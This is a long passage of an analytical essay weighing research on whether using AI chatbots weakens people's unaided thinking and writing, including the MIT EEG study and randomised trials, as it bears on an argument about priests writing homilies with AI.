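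William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, tested on himself whether exercise strengthens memory and reported the result in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Over eight days, he spent about 132 minutes learning 158 lines of a poem by Victor Hugo. He then spent 38 days memorising the first book of Milton's *Paradise Lost* to train his memory. When he returned to Hugo, the next 158 lines took him about 151 minutes. He admitted that he was tired by then, and some of the people he persuaded to try something similar improved slightly. James concluded that practice gives people better methods of memorising but does not change their basic power of retention.

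A few trials by a professor and his acquaintances prove little. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) ran more systematic experiments, reported in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions*. In one, people practised estimating the areas of paper rectangles until they were much better at it, then tried larger pieces of paper and other shapes. Only part of the improvement carried over, and unevenly. Thorndike and Woodworth argued that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share particular elements.

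Edward Thorndike later studied the question in schools. In *Mental Discipline in High School Studies* (1924), he reported tests of 8,564 pupils at the beginning and end of a school year. He found that the subjects they had studied made very little difference to how much their reasoning improved. He thought Latin had a good reputation because clever pupils took it and teachers credited Latin for the pupils' ability, which is another case of reverse causation.

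A century later, companies revived the argument to sell computer games that they said would sharpen the mind. Simons, Boot and colleagues (2016), in *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?*, reviewed the studies that the companies and their supporters cited. People who trained got much better at the games, but there was less evidence that they improved at closely related tasks, and little that they improved at distantly related ones or in daily life. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined earlier meta-analyses and found that the benefit for distantly related tasks was about zero after allowing for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

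The taxi drivers fit this pattern too. In *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, Woollett and Maguire found that drivers were better than other people at learning their way around an unfamiliar town. The drivers' skill transferred to this very similar task, but not to memory in general. In *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, drivers were better than the comparison group at judging distances between London landmarks but worse at remembering pairs of words.

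Two findings are more encouraging. Edwards, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Speed of processing training results in lower risk of dementia*, followed about 2,800 older Americans for ten years after a randomised trial. Those who had practised spotting objects quickly on a screen were 29 per cent less likely to develop dementia than those who had no training. The benefit was surprisingly large for so little practice, but groups trained in memory or reasoning had no clear benefit.

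Schooling is the more important exception. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by between one and five points. Some of those studies used changes in the law that kept pupils at school longer, which makes it much less likely that higher IQ caused the extra schooling. So mental exercise can apparently improve general ability. But a year at school is more than a thousand hours of reading, mathematics, science and argument, mostly at an age when the mind is still developing. Few priests spend anywhere near that long on homilies, and the work is much less varied.

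Leo's argument is weakest where it moves from homily writing to "intelligence". If practicing one task does little for distant tasks, giving it up should do them little harm. This inference could be wrong, because the training studies measure what people gain by adding practice, and hardly anyone has measured what they lose by stopping something they have done every week for decades. But anyone who thinks stopping does widespread harm still needs to explain why practice has such narrow benefits.

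The warning is more plausible if it is limited to tasks that share elements, in Thorndike and Woodworth's sense, with writing a homily. To write one, a priest has to read a difficult text closely, decide what it means, find one point worth making and put it in words that a mixed congregation can follow. He needs much the same abilities to give a funeral address, talk to parents before a baptism, or answer a teenager who asks why God allows suffering. If he stops writing homilies, he may get worse at those tasks too, unless they give him enough practice on their own.

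## What do brain recordings and surveys of AI users show?

The study people cite most often for the claim that AI weakens the mind is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab. It measured brain activity while people wrote short essays, some with ChatGPT and some without. One essay question, whether true loyalty requires unconditional support, is fairly close to a homily topic, so the experiment is more relevant to Leo's priests than studies of mazes or brain-training games. It provides fairly good evidence for one step of his argument, that a person who writes with AI skips much of the mental exercise, but much weaker evidence that any ability then fades.

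### What the electrodes record

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the tiny voltage changes that brain cells produce. Researchers sort the rhythms in this voltage by speed, from delta (below 4 cycles a second) through theta and alpha to beta (12 to 30 cycles). The participants wore headsets with 32 electrodes, each taking 500 readings a second.

"Connectivity" is a statistical estimate based on these readings. If the signal at one electrode helps predict the signal at another a moment later, beyond what the second signal's own past predicts, researchers treat the first area as influencing the second. Kosmyna and colleagues estimated this for every pair of electrodes, in both directions and separately for each rhythm, typically using the last five readings (a hundredth of a second).

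The word "connectivity" suggests wiring, but connectivity of this kind can change from one minute to the next, depending on what someone is doing. EEG also can't reliably pick up deep structures such as the hippocampus, the part that grew in London's trainee taxi drivers, so the experiment couldn't have detected that sort of physical change. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Nataliya Kosmyna says that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. Someone with a busy brain may be absorbed in a task, thinking inefficiently or feeling overwhelmed.

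### Less connectivity with more help

The 54 participants had an average age of 23, and most were students at universities around Boston. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, one could use Google and ordinary websites but no AI, and one had no tools. Everyone attended three sessions over four months. At each session they chose one of three questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and had 20 minutes to write.

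The group without tools had the strongest connectivity and the ChatGPT group had the weakest. Compared with the group without tools, total connectivity was 34 to 48 per cent lower in the search group, depending on the rhythm, and up to 55 per cent lower in the ChatGPT group. In the alpha rhythm, Kosmyna and colleagues counted 79 significant links for the group without tools and 42 for the ChatGPT group.

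Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), a group of researchers in Vienna and Dresden, think these results should be interpreted more cautiously. In *Commentary on Kosmyna, N., Hauptmann, E. …*, they calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. By the same method, the more usual and less demanding standard of 80 per cent would require roughly 100 people, still nearly twice as many as took part. Small studies miss real effects, and the effects they do detect tend to look bigger than they are.

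The number of tests is a separate problem. Thirty-two electrodes make about a thousand directed pairs. Testing a thousand pairs at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about 50 "significant" differences even if the tools had no effect on the brain. Kosmyna and colleagues write that they corrected for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but Stanković and colleagues couldn't tell whether the correction covered all of the tests. They also point out that the ChatGPT group is ahead on the number of links in the beta rhythm.

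The reporting also contains slips. Kosmyna and colleagues describe one alpha link as stronger without tools, but their values show the reverse, with 0.02 without tools and 0.1 with ChatGPT. The 0.1 may be a misprint for 0.01.

The general result is still easy to believe, though the exact percentages are less trustworthy. By the third session the ChatGPT group was mostly copying and pasting, with little editing, which should take less thought than composing an essay.

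### Quoting one's own essay

After each session an interviewer asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, and to say how much of the essay was their own. Out of 18 people in each group, the following numbers succeeded or claimed full ownership:

| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted correctly, session 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
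| Quoted correctly, session 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

The sample size matters little for the first row, because a gap between none of 18 and 16 of 18 is far too large to be chance. But most of the gap had disappeared by the second session, when, as Kosmyna and colleagues note, participants knew that the question was coming. ChatGPT users could evidently remember a sentence when they had a reason to. The first result therefore looks more like inattention than damaged memory, although the gap widened slightly in the third session.

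The search group's results fit poorly with the idea that relying on tools weakens the mind. Its members quoted from their essays about as well as people with no tools, despite having much lower brain connectivity. Stanković and colleagues argue that if handing over mental work did harm in proportion to the amount handed over, this group should have shown some impairment. A simpler explanation is that people who search the web usually still write their own sentences, while people who paste from ChatGPT have to remember sentences they didn't write. A priest would probably have the same trouble quoting a homily he had copied from a book.

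Reciting a sentence is also a poor test of whether someone has understood an argument. Summarising the main points is a better test, and the interviewers asked participants to do that as well, but Kosmyna and colleagues don't report how well each group did at this.

The answers about ownership are harder to interpret than they look. In the first session, three ChatGPT users said none of the essay was theirs, and nobody in the other groups did. But the search group was less likely than the ChatGPT group to claim full ownership. Stanković and colleagues suggest that such answers may only describe who wrote what. If so, a priest who says that Sunday's homily isn't really his may be giving an accurate report, and we couldn't infer from it whether he could have written one.

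### The fourth session

Only the fourth session provides evidence about what happens after people stop using AI. Eighteen participants returned, nine from the ChatGPT group and nine from the group without tools, and the researchers swapped the two groups' conditions without warning. Each participant wrote again on a topic from an earlier session.

When the ChatGPT users switched to writing without tools, their brain connectivity was higher than that of the no-tools group in its first session, but lower than that group's peaks in its second and third. Kosmyna and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier reliance on AI had left some brain networks less engaged.

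However, this was the former ChatGPT users' first unaided essay in the experiment. The other group had already practised writing unaided under the same conditions by its second and third sessions. Nobody had recorded the ChatGPT group writing alone at the start, so we can't tell whether its members had declined. At most, the comparison could show that they had missed some practice, which would be a mild failure to acquire a skill, not deskilling.

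Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, said in Scientific American that the topic could explain some of the difference, because rewriting an essay on a familiar topic may use different mental resources from writing on a new one. People who had written their first three essays unaided showed a rise in connectivity when they were given ChatGPT, although Green said one might have expected a fall. Perhaps they were comparing its suggestions with what they had already written.

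The quoting results from this session matter most for Leo's argument, but Kosmyna and colleagues report them in two contradictory ways. In their results section, only one of the nine people who had just switched to ChatGPT quoted correctly, compared with seven of the nine former ChatGPT users who were now writing alone. In the discussion, they reverse the figures, so the former ChatGPT users do worse. Stanković and colleagues point out that this reversal could change the interpretation considerably.

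If the discussion section is right, poor recall lasted after people stopped using ChatGPT, which would be a small piece of evidence for Leo's worry. If the results section is right, poor recall affected whoever was using ChatGPT that day and disappeared once they stopped. The results section seems more likely to be correct, because it describes the group with poor recall as using ChatGPT to improve earlier essays, and its version matches the pattern of the first session. Kosmyna and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

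Only three of the nine former ChatGPT users recognised all three topics they had written about, whereas all nine people from the other group did. This suggests that people remember their essays less well when they write them with ChatGPT. But someone can forget an old essay and still write as well as before.

The marks are closer to a test of unaided performance. Both the teachers and an AI judge scored the former ChatGPT users' unaided essays highly, although the essays reused some phrases typical of ChatGPT. Essays by nine people on familiar topics can't prove that AI did them no harm, but the marks show no sign of lost ability. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

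### What "cognitive debt" means

Kosmyna and colleagues call the harm they suspect "cognitive debt", a metaphor from software. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the metaphor to Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared releasing immature code to taking on a debt, since it saves time at first and causes trouble later. As Kosmyna and colleagues define it, a person accumulates cognitive debt when repeated reliance on systems like ChatGPT replaces the effort of independent thinking. They expect the later harms to include less critical inquiry, less creativity and greater vulnerability to manipulation.

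The experiment is poor evidence for or against lasting harm. Three 20-minute essays add up to one hour of writing with ChatGPT in four months, which is very little exposure if AI wears down people's ability to write slowly. Participants, including those in the group without tools, could presumably also use ChatGPT as they liked between sessions.

The term has since taken on looser meanings. Some software researchers use it for a team's fading understanding of its own program. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026), a paper about a self-check for AI users, uses it for the reduced brain engagement itself. By that definition the experiment did more or less find cognitive debt, because ChatGPT users had lower connectivity while they wrote. But "debt" normally suggests that their abilities will suffer later, and the experiment gives little reason to think they will. Readers who confuse the two meanings can easily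 mistake a measurement of effort for evidence of decline.

Sensors on a man's thighs would record less activity when he takes the lift than when he climbs the stairs. This would show that he was skipping some exercise, but to find out whether his legs had become weaker, someone would have to make him climb the stairs. Similarly, to find out whether using AI had weakened a priest's ability to write homilies, someone would have to make him write one without it. Low mental effort may also be a sign of skill. Kosmyna and colleagues themselves suggest that connectivity fell in the ChatGPT group's third session because participants had become familiar with the setup and their brains were working more efficiently. Connectivity in three of the four rhythms also fell between the second and third sessions in the group without tools.

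Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, tell journalists to avoid the words "dumb", "brain rot" and "damage", and say that peer review, in which other experts check a paper before a journal accepts it, has only just begun. The paper itself uses stronger language, referring to "a likely decrease in learning skills". The project's website, also titled *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, has wording that fits the evidence better, describing a need to explore "any potential changes in learning skills".

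Other teams have recorded the brain activity of people using ChatGPT. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, describes a small but growing number of such studies. More recordings could settle how much less the brain works when people use AI.

### What surveys of AI users can show

Surveys reach many more people than brain recordings and cover ordinary work. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information, and collected 936 examples of how they used AI at work. According to Alam's summary, workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. Their work also shifted from solving problems towards checking AI output and fitting it into their tasks.

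These are people's own accounts of how hard they thought. People may misremember, or may not notice thinking that comes easily to them. Even accurate answers would describe only what people did, not what they could have done. A worker may trust AI mostly with routine jobs that never needed much thought. Checking a draft also exercises the mind, though differently from composing one. A priest who checks an AI homily for errors of doctrine is using his judgment, but he isn't practising how to begin a homily or find an example that a congregation will remember.

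Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, came closer to the claim that AI weakens general thinking ability. Among his 666 participants, those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking, and the link was strongest among younger people. Cognitive offloading "mediated" the link, which means roughly that heavy users also offloaded more mental work, and that differences in offloading statistically accounted for at least part of the link.

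A mediation analysis doesn't establish that one thing causes another, because it can't rule out reverse causation or a third factor that affects both. Someone who is overworked and short of sleep, for example, might use AI more and reason worse, and giving up AI wouldn't make them less tired.

The influence could also run in both directions. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and colleagues, who propose a vicious circle. Delegating work to AI makes students less able to do it alone, so they rely on AI even more. This is plausible, and it would be a concern for a young priest. But a single survey can't show whether AI weakens students or weaker students just rely on it more. Distinguishing the two takes a randomised trial that ends with a test taken without AI, and some researchers have now run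 such trials.

Alam's self-check asks people about their recent habits and reports how much they seem to be offloading. Alam recommends that users read a high score as a description of their behaviour, because this research "does not establish that I am suffering, declining, or harmed".

### A widely reported paper under investigation

A large sample and a respected publisher don't guarantee that a finding is reliable. In April 2026, *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, a journal of the American Psychological Association, published a paper by Sarah Baldeo, who runs a consultancy on AI and neuroscience. The paper reports on 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada who did work-like tasks with AI. The association issued a press release about the paper, which Time and Futurism covered.

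The journal then opened an investigation, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*. Sandra Grinschgl, who studies cognitive offloading at the University of Bern, had noticed that the bars in one chart didn't match their labels. She and two colleagues looked further and concluded that the results as reported "appear to be mathematically impossible". They also doubted that Baldeo could have recruited around 600 senior leaders and executives, who rarely take part in such research. Other readers found a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

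Baldeo blames the chart on a rendering error and has supplied a different reference. She has given the journal proof of ethical approval, which the published paper omitted. The investigation was still under way in June 2026 and isn't a finding of misconduct.

The title of Baldeo's paper refers to executive function (roughly, the ability to plan and control one's thinking) and to cognitive harm. Ian Hussey, one of the Bern researchers, pointed out that she had measured neither. Her data concern people's confidence and how much they relied on AI. Baldeo says the paper makes no claim about cognitive decline. She has written on LinkedIn that generative AI "is NOT destroying your brain", but measurements of confidence can't support that claim either. Even if the journal clears the paper, its data won't show how well those 1,923 people can work without AI.

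## Do people do worse once the AI is taken away?

In most of the randomised trials so far, people who worked with AI did worse than others once it was taken away. A few trials found no harm, and the one most like writing a homily found a benefit. Where AI did harm, the main cause seems to have been missed practice. That fits claim (b), that a young priest who starts with AI never learns to write homilies, better than claim (a), that an experienced one gets worse.

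### Fractions with and without help

The most direct test comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), who ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, everyone got 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Participants were randomly assigned either to do all 15 alone or to have an AI assistant, GPT-5, for the first twelve. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. They then removed the assistant without warning, and participants did the last three problems alone.

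Both groups saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, so they could learn from their mistakes. They could also skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their score. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

While they had the assistant, people solved more problems than the control group. The table gives the results for the final three problems, which everyone did without AI. The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third tested reading comprehension.

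| | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control | Effect on solving (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| 2. Fractions again (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| 3. Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people in the AI group could solve three by asking the assistant. Altogether the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

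In the second experiment, everyone did three easy problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers dropped people who got none of those right. They also gave the control group a side panel of solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI. This controlled for the possibility that people do worse simply because something disappears from the screen. The two groups now lost about the same share of people, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The effect size of −0.20 is small, and puts the average person in the AI group at about the 42nd percentile of the control group. The difference in how often people skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance.

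The third experiment is closer to a priest's work because it used reading questions from SAT practice papers, five with AI and then three without. The gap was larger again, but with only 168 people, the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.7.

In all three experiments, the AI group skipped more problems, which could account for roughly half of its deficit if people would otherwise have solved the problems they skipped. So part of the harm may be to people's willingness to try rather than their ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen an AI finish a task in seconds, doing it themselves feels like more work than it used to. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. The first explanation resembles Leo's warning in *Magnifica Humanitas* that easy answers may extinguish the desire to ask questions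 more than it resembles his muscle argument.

### The people who asked for the answer

After the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, 27 per cent that they had asked it for hints or clarification, and 12 per cent that they hadn't used it. Those who used it mainly for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints or clarification and 77 per cent for the control group.

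People chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't. Someone who just wants to finish and get paid is likely to ask for answers and then put little effort into the last three problems. Liu and colleagues note that the groups had done about equally well on the problems at the start, but three easy problems measure skill only crudely, and patience even more so.

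The people who ignored the assistant solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent in the control group. Both groups had practised without AI, so avoiding it can't explain the difference. More likely, people who turn down free answers are keener or better at fractions. If so, there were fewer such people in the other groups, and the answer-seekers' low score probably reflects who they were as well as what they did. The comparison of 71 per cent with 77 per cent doesn't have this problem, because people were assigned to those groups at random.

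In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The same caution applies here, because people who find such puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help in the first place.

### Learning something new

In the best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice, then tested them without any help. The experiment took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students used a tool similar to ordinary ChatGPT, some used a version set up as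 a tutor, and the rest had only their books and notes.

The ordinary version raised marks on the practice problems by 48 per cent. When its users later sat an exam without AI, their marks were 17 per cent lower than those of students who had never had it. The tutor version, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice marks by 127 per cent and removed most of the later harm. Its users still did only about as well in the exam as students with no AI.

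Someone can therefore do good work with AI without learning much, and may not notice. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Hamsa Bastani teaches, reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned. A young priest whose congregation praises his AI-assisted homilies could easily make the same mistake.

Before chatbots existed, psychologists had a theory that people often learn more when practice feels hard, because recalling things and correcting errors is part of how they learn. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork call such obstacles "desirable difficulties". A tool that removes them makes practice easier but may make it less useful.

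Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among working programmers. Alex Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, so the finding doesn't obviously benefit his employer. More than half of the 52 participants had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

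The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, an effect size of 0.74. Shen and Tamkin call this 17 per cent, but 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, so they had practised what those questions tested. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

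Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in different ways. Four people who had it write everything scored 39 per cent on average, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two others had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own methods, so the percentages are very weak evidence of how each method affects scores.

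In the first of Shen and Tamkin's trial runs, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25 per cent, and the researchers then moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings. Trials that trust participants not to use AI may have many such people in their control groups, which would tend to hide any effect of AI, good or bad.

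*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) describes one trial that relied on trust. Like priests preparing homilies, its 120 participants, business students at a Brazilian university, had to prepare a talk. They had two weeks to prepare ten minutes on artificial intelligence, and were randomly assigned either to a group that could use ChatGPT or to one that had to work without chatbots. About 45 days later, 85 of them took a surprise multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5 per cent of the answers right and the other group 68.5 per cent, an effect size of 0.68. But the test measured what the students knew, not whether they could prepare another talk.

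The students who used ChatGPT had spent an average of 3.2 hours preparing, and the others 5.8 hours. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in scores shrank from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. Much of the gap may therefore have come from spending less time on the subject, and saving time is one of the main reasons people use AI.

Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. His data can't show this, because he didn't test the students' knowledge when they finished preparing. For his forgetting curves, he assumed that both groups started at 100 per cent. The ChatGPT users may have learned less and then forgotten it at the normal rate.

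In another trial, described in *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition, using either ChatGPT or Google without its AI summaries. The ChatGPT group did worse on average on a final test, especially on questions that required judgment, such as comparing two meal plans. Both groups had help, so having help can't by itself explain the difference. Google users still had to choose among sources and compare them, while ChatGPT users left much of that to the chatbot.

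### Evidence from ordinary study

Trials like these cover days or weeks at most. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths programme. Their 3.2 million records of students working on maths topics don't show who used AI, and nobody had assigned students to use it.

To get round this, the researchers compared two types of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but getting a chatbot to do a problem that involves adjusting a graph on the screen is much harder. A change in the students or the software should affect both types. If AI is responsible, students should start to spend less time on word problems than on graph problems only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

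Over the next eleven quarters, college students' time on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems, and high-school students' time fell by 31 per cent. There was no detectable change among pupils in their fifth year of school, who probably have less freedom to use chatbots. On college placement tests, students sped up on word problems when they were unsupervised, but not when someone was watching.

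This is strong evidence that many students hand word problems to AI. The evidence that they then know less is weaker. It comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised placement tests, not from the 3.2 million records. On these tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. For a student who would otherwise get 75 per cent right, that means a drop to about 69 per cent. The estimate is very uncertain, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent.

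On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI is likely to produce both a fall on supervised tests and a rise on unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have separate causes. Students using AI during unsupervised tests would explain the rise, while the fall could come from something else that makes word problems harder, such as weaker reading. Cheating would hide that weakness on the unsupervised tests. The test records also begin only in the summer of 2020, so the data from before ChatGPT come largely from the pandemic, when schooling was disrupted.

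AI is still the most likely explanation, because students spent less time studying the same type of problem. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The fifth, Sina Rismanchian, suspects students may also be giving up the mental work of writing, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*, but maths records can't show that.

The reported losses were much larger in a Chinese study. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes pupils whose homework marks rose by 18 per cent within six months of starting to use AI, while their average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. But their marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent. After about two years, their results in the national entrance exams were 18 to 24 per cent lower.

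These figures are hard to believe. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* gives the loss on one set of exams as 1.3 standard deviations. That is close to the average loss Arthur, Bennett and colleagues found in people who had not practised a skill for more than a year, whereas these pupils were presumably still going to lessons. The pupils also self-reported when they had started using AI, and some may have started because they were already falling behind. The researchers assume that users and non-users would otherwise have developed in the same way. In a simpler comparison from the same study, the average gap in the entrance exams was only 5 to 6 per cent, although many of those pupils had started using AI recently.

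### Trials that found no harm

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a boss. Participants had to use a short report to work out what had gone wrong in a business, such as a café, and propose a solution. The researchers randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant. It greatly improved their answers, by 0.83 standard deviations for the more educated participants and 1.24 for the less educated.

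Everyone then answered questions about the same case without AI, and people who had used it did no worse than the control group. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI did slightly better than the control group (by 0.17 standard deviations), while there was no clear difference among the more educated. Cruces and colleagues say that some of the gains "carry over", but they avoid calling this learning because nobody had to solve a new problem.

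That probably explains much of the difference from Liu and colleagues' results. A participant in Argentina could do well in the follow-up by remembering what the assistant had said about the café, but remembering the answer to one fraction problem doesn't give you the answer to the next. Similarly, a priest may be able to explain on Monday what his AI-assisted homily was about and still struggle to write the next one alone. Cruces and colleagues also estimate that 13 per cent of their control group secretly used AI, which would have made a small harm harder to detect.

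Among participants who got a lot of help from the assistant, those who spent more time on the task did much better in the follow-up than those who rushed, although their original answers were about equally good. People chose how long to spend, so the difference may partly reflect how conscientious they were.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) is the most relevant trial for homilies because it tested people's unaided writing. In supervised sessions, undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay about it, some with AI and some without. They then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the first test and kept most of that advantage a week later. The essays written with AI were not much better than the others, but when everyone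 wrote unaided a week later, those who had used AI wrote better essays, in both style and relevance.

If using AI quickly damaged people's writing, the result should have been the opposite. An earlier version of Contractor and Reyes's paper, from March 2026, attributes part of the benefit to students with AI spending less time writing and more time finding things out. Barcaui's students, who were preparing in their own time, apparently kept much of the time they saved for themselves. AI's effect on a preacher might likewise depend on whether he spends the time it saves on the Scripture readings or on something else.

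Contractor and Reyes' trial had only 211 participants, according to Fan's (2026) review of this research, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Fan adds that students who used AI to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once it was gone. But the students again chose how to use the AI, which limits that comparison. Writing one essay with AI is also very different from using it every week for years.

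Other writing experiments found neither lasting benefit nor lasting harm. Fan describes one with 117 participants in which ChatGPT raised essay marks but made no detectable difference to how much people learned. Shen and Tamkin mention another, by Wu and colleagues, in which AI helped people write better Facebook posts, performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement disappeared when they did other tasks alone afterwards.

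A second school trial had a more encouraging result than the one in Turkey. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, 2025), some students in four high-school classes had GPT-4 sessions instead of ordinary homework. They learned no less than the others, and one group learned more. The AI acted as a tutor here too, so the result is consistent with Bastani and colleagues' finding that a tutor does less harm than an ordinary chatbot.

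### What the meta-analyses add

Fan cites two meta-analyses that favour AI, but they don't settle the matter. One found an average gain of about 0.7 standard deviations from using ChatGPT. The other, limited to maths education, found a gain of 0.42, but also signs of substantial publication bias towards positive results.

A bigger problem is that researchers in this field often measure how well people do while they still have the AI. Leo's argument is about unaided ability, so those results are almost no help in judging it. According to Fan, reviews that separate assisted from unaided results find a "short-term boost, uncertain transfer". Many of the studies are also too small. In a review of 56 of them, only 21 per cent had enough participants to meet minimum standards.

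*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that study length made no significant difference to results. This is only weak evidence that harm doesn't build up over time, because few controlled studies last long. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students, but it compared types of AI feedback with one another, so it can't show what would have happened without AI. Nobody seems to have run a trial in which people wrote with AI for months and then wrote without it.

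### Missed practice or lost ability?

Fan writes the change in a person's unaided ability as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is the ability before a period of AI use and K₁ is the ability afterwards. A person has lost ability only if ΔK is negative. Most of these trials show only that ΔK is smaller after using AI than after working without it, which is a much weaker result.

Suppose two groups of seminarians start out earning 40 marks out of 100 for their homilies. After a year, those who practised alone earn 60 and those who practised with AI earn 50. The second group scores ten marks lower than it would have without AI, and their teachers would be right to worry, but every one of them may still write better than he did at the start.

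Most of the harm in these trials is probably a failure to learn, since none of the participants had much existing skill in the subject to lose. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had never used Trio, Barcaui's students had no formal training in AI, and Bastani and colleagues' students were learning maths from their school curriculum. The trials are therefore fairly good evidence for claim (b), though none of them involved learning to preach. They provide very little evidence about a priest who has written his own homilies for thirty years.

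Liu and colleagues' experiments come closest to an exception, since most adults learned fractions and reading long ago. In the second experiment, the answer-seekers did 11 percentage points worse on the final problems than on the ones at the start, while the control group stayed level. But people don't unlearn fractions in a quarter of an hour, and even an unused muscle takes far longer than that to waste. More likely, the control group was warmed up from having just worked through about a dozen fraction problems, while many in the AI group were not and may have been annoyed to lose the AI's help.

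A third group that spent the practice period on something unrelated, such as watching a film, could test this explanation. If the AI group did no worse than this group, AI would have done no harm beyond taking the place of practice. None of the trials described here had such a group.

Liu and colleagues also don't know whether the effect lasts, because they tested people immediately after removing the AI. They fear that it could accumulate over months or years of daily use. Whether it does depends on why people do worse. If they are just annoyed or not warmed up, they should recover by the next morning, and the same small drop could recur every week without ever becoming a lost ability. But missed practice does accumulate, and a seminarian who uses AI for every practice homily will have missed all of that practice by the time he is ordained.

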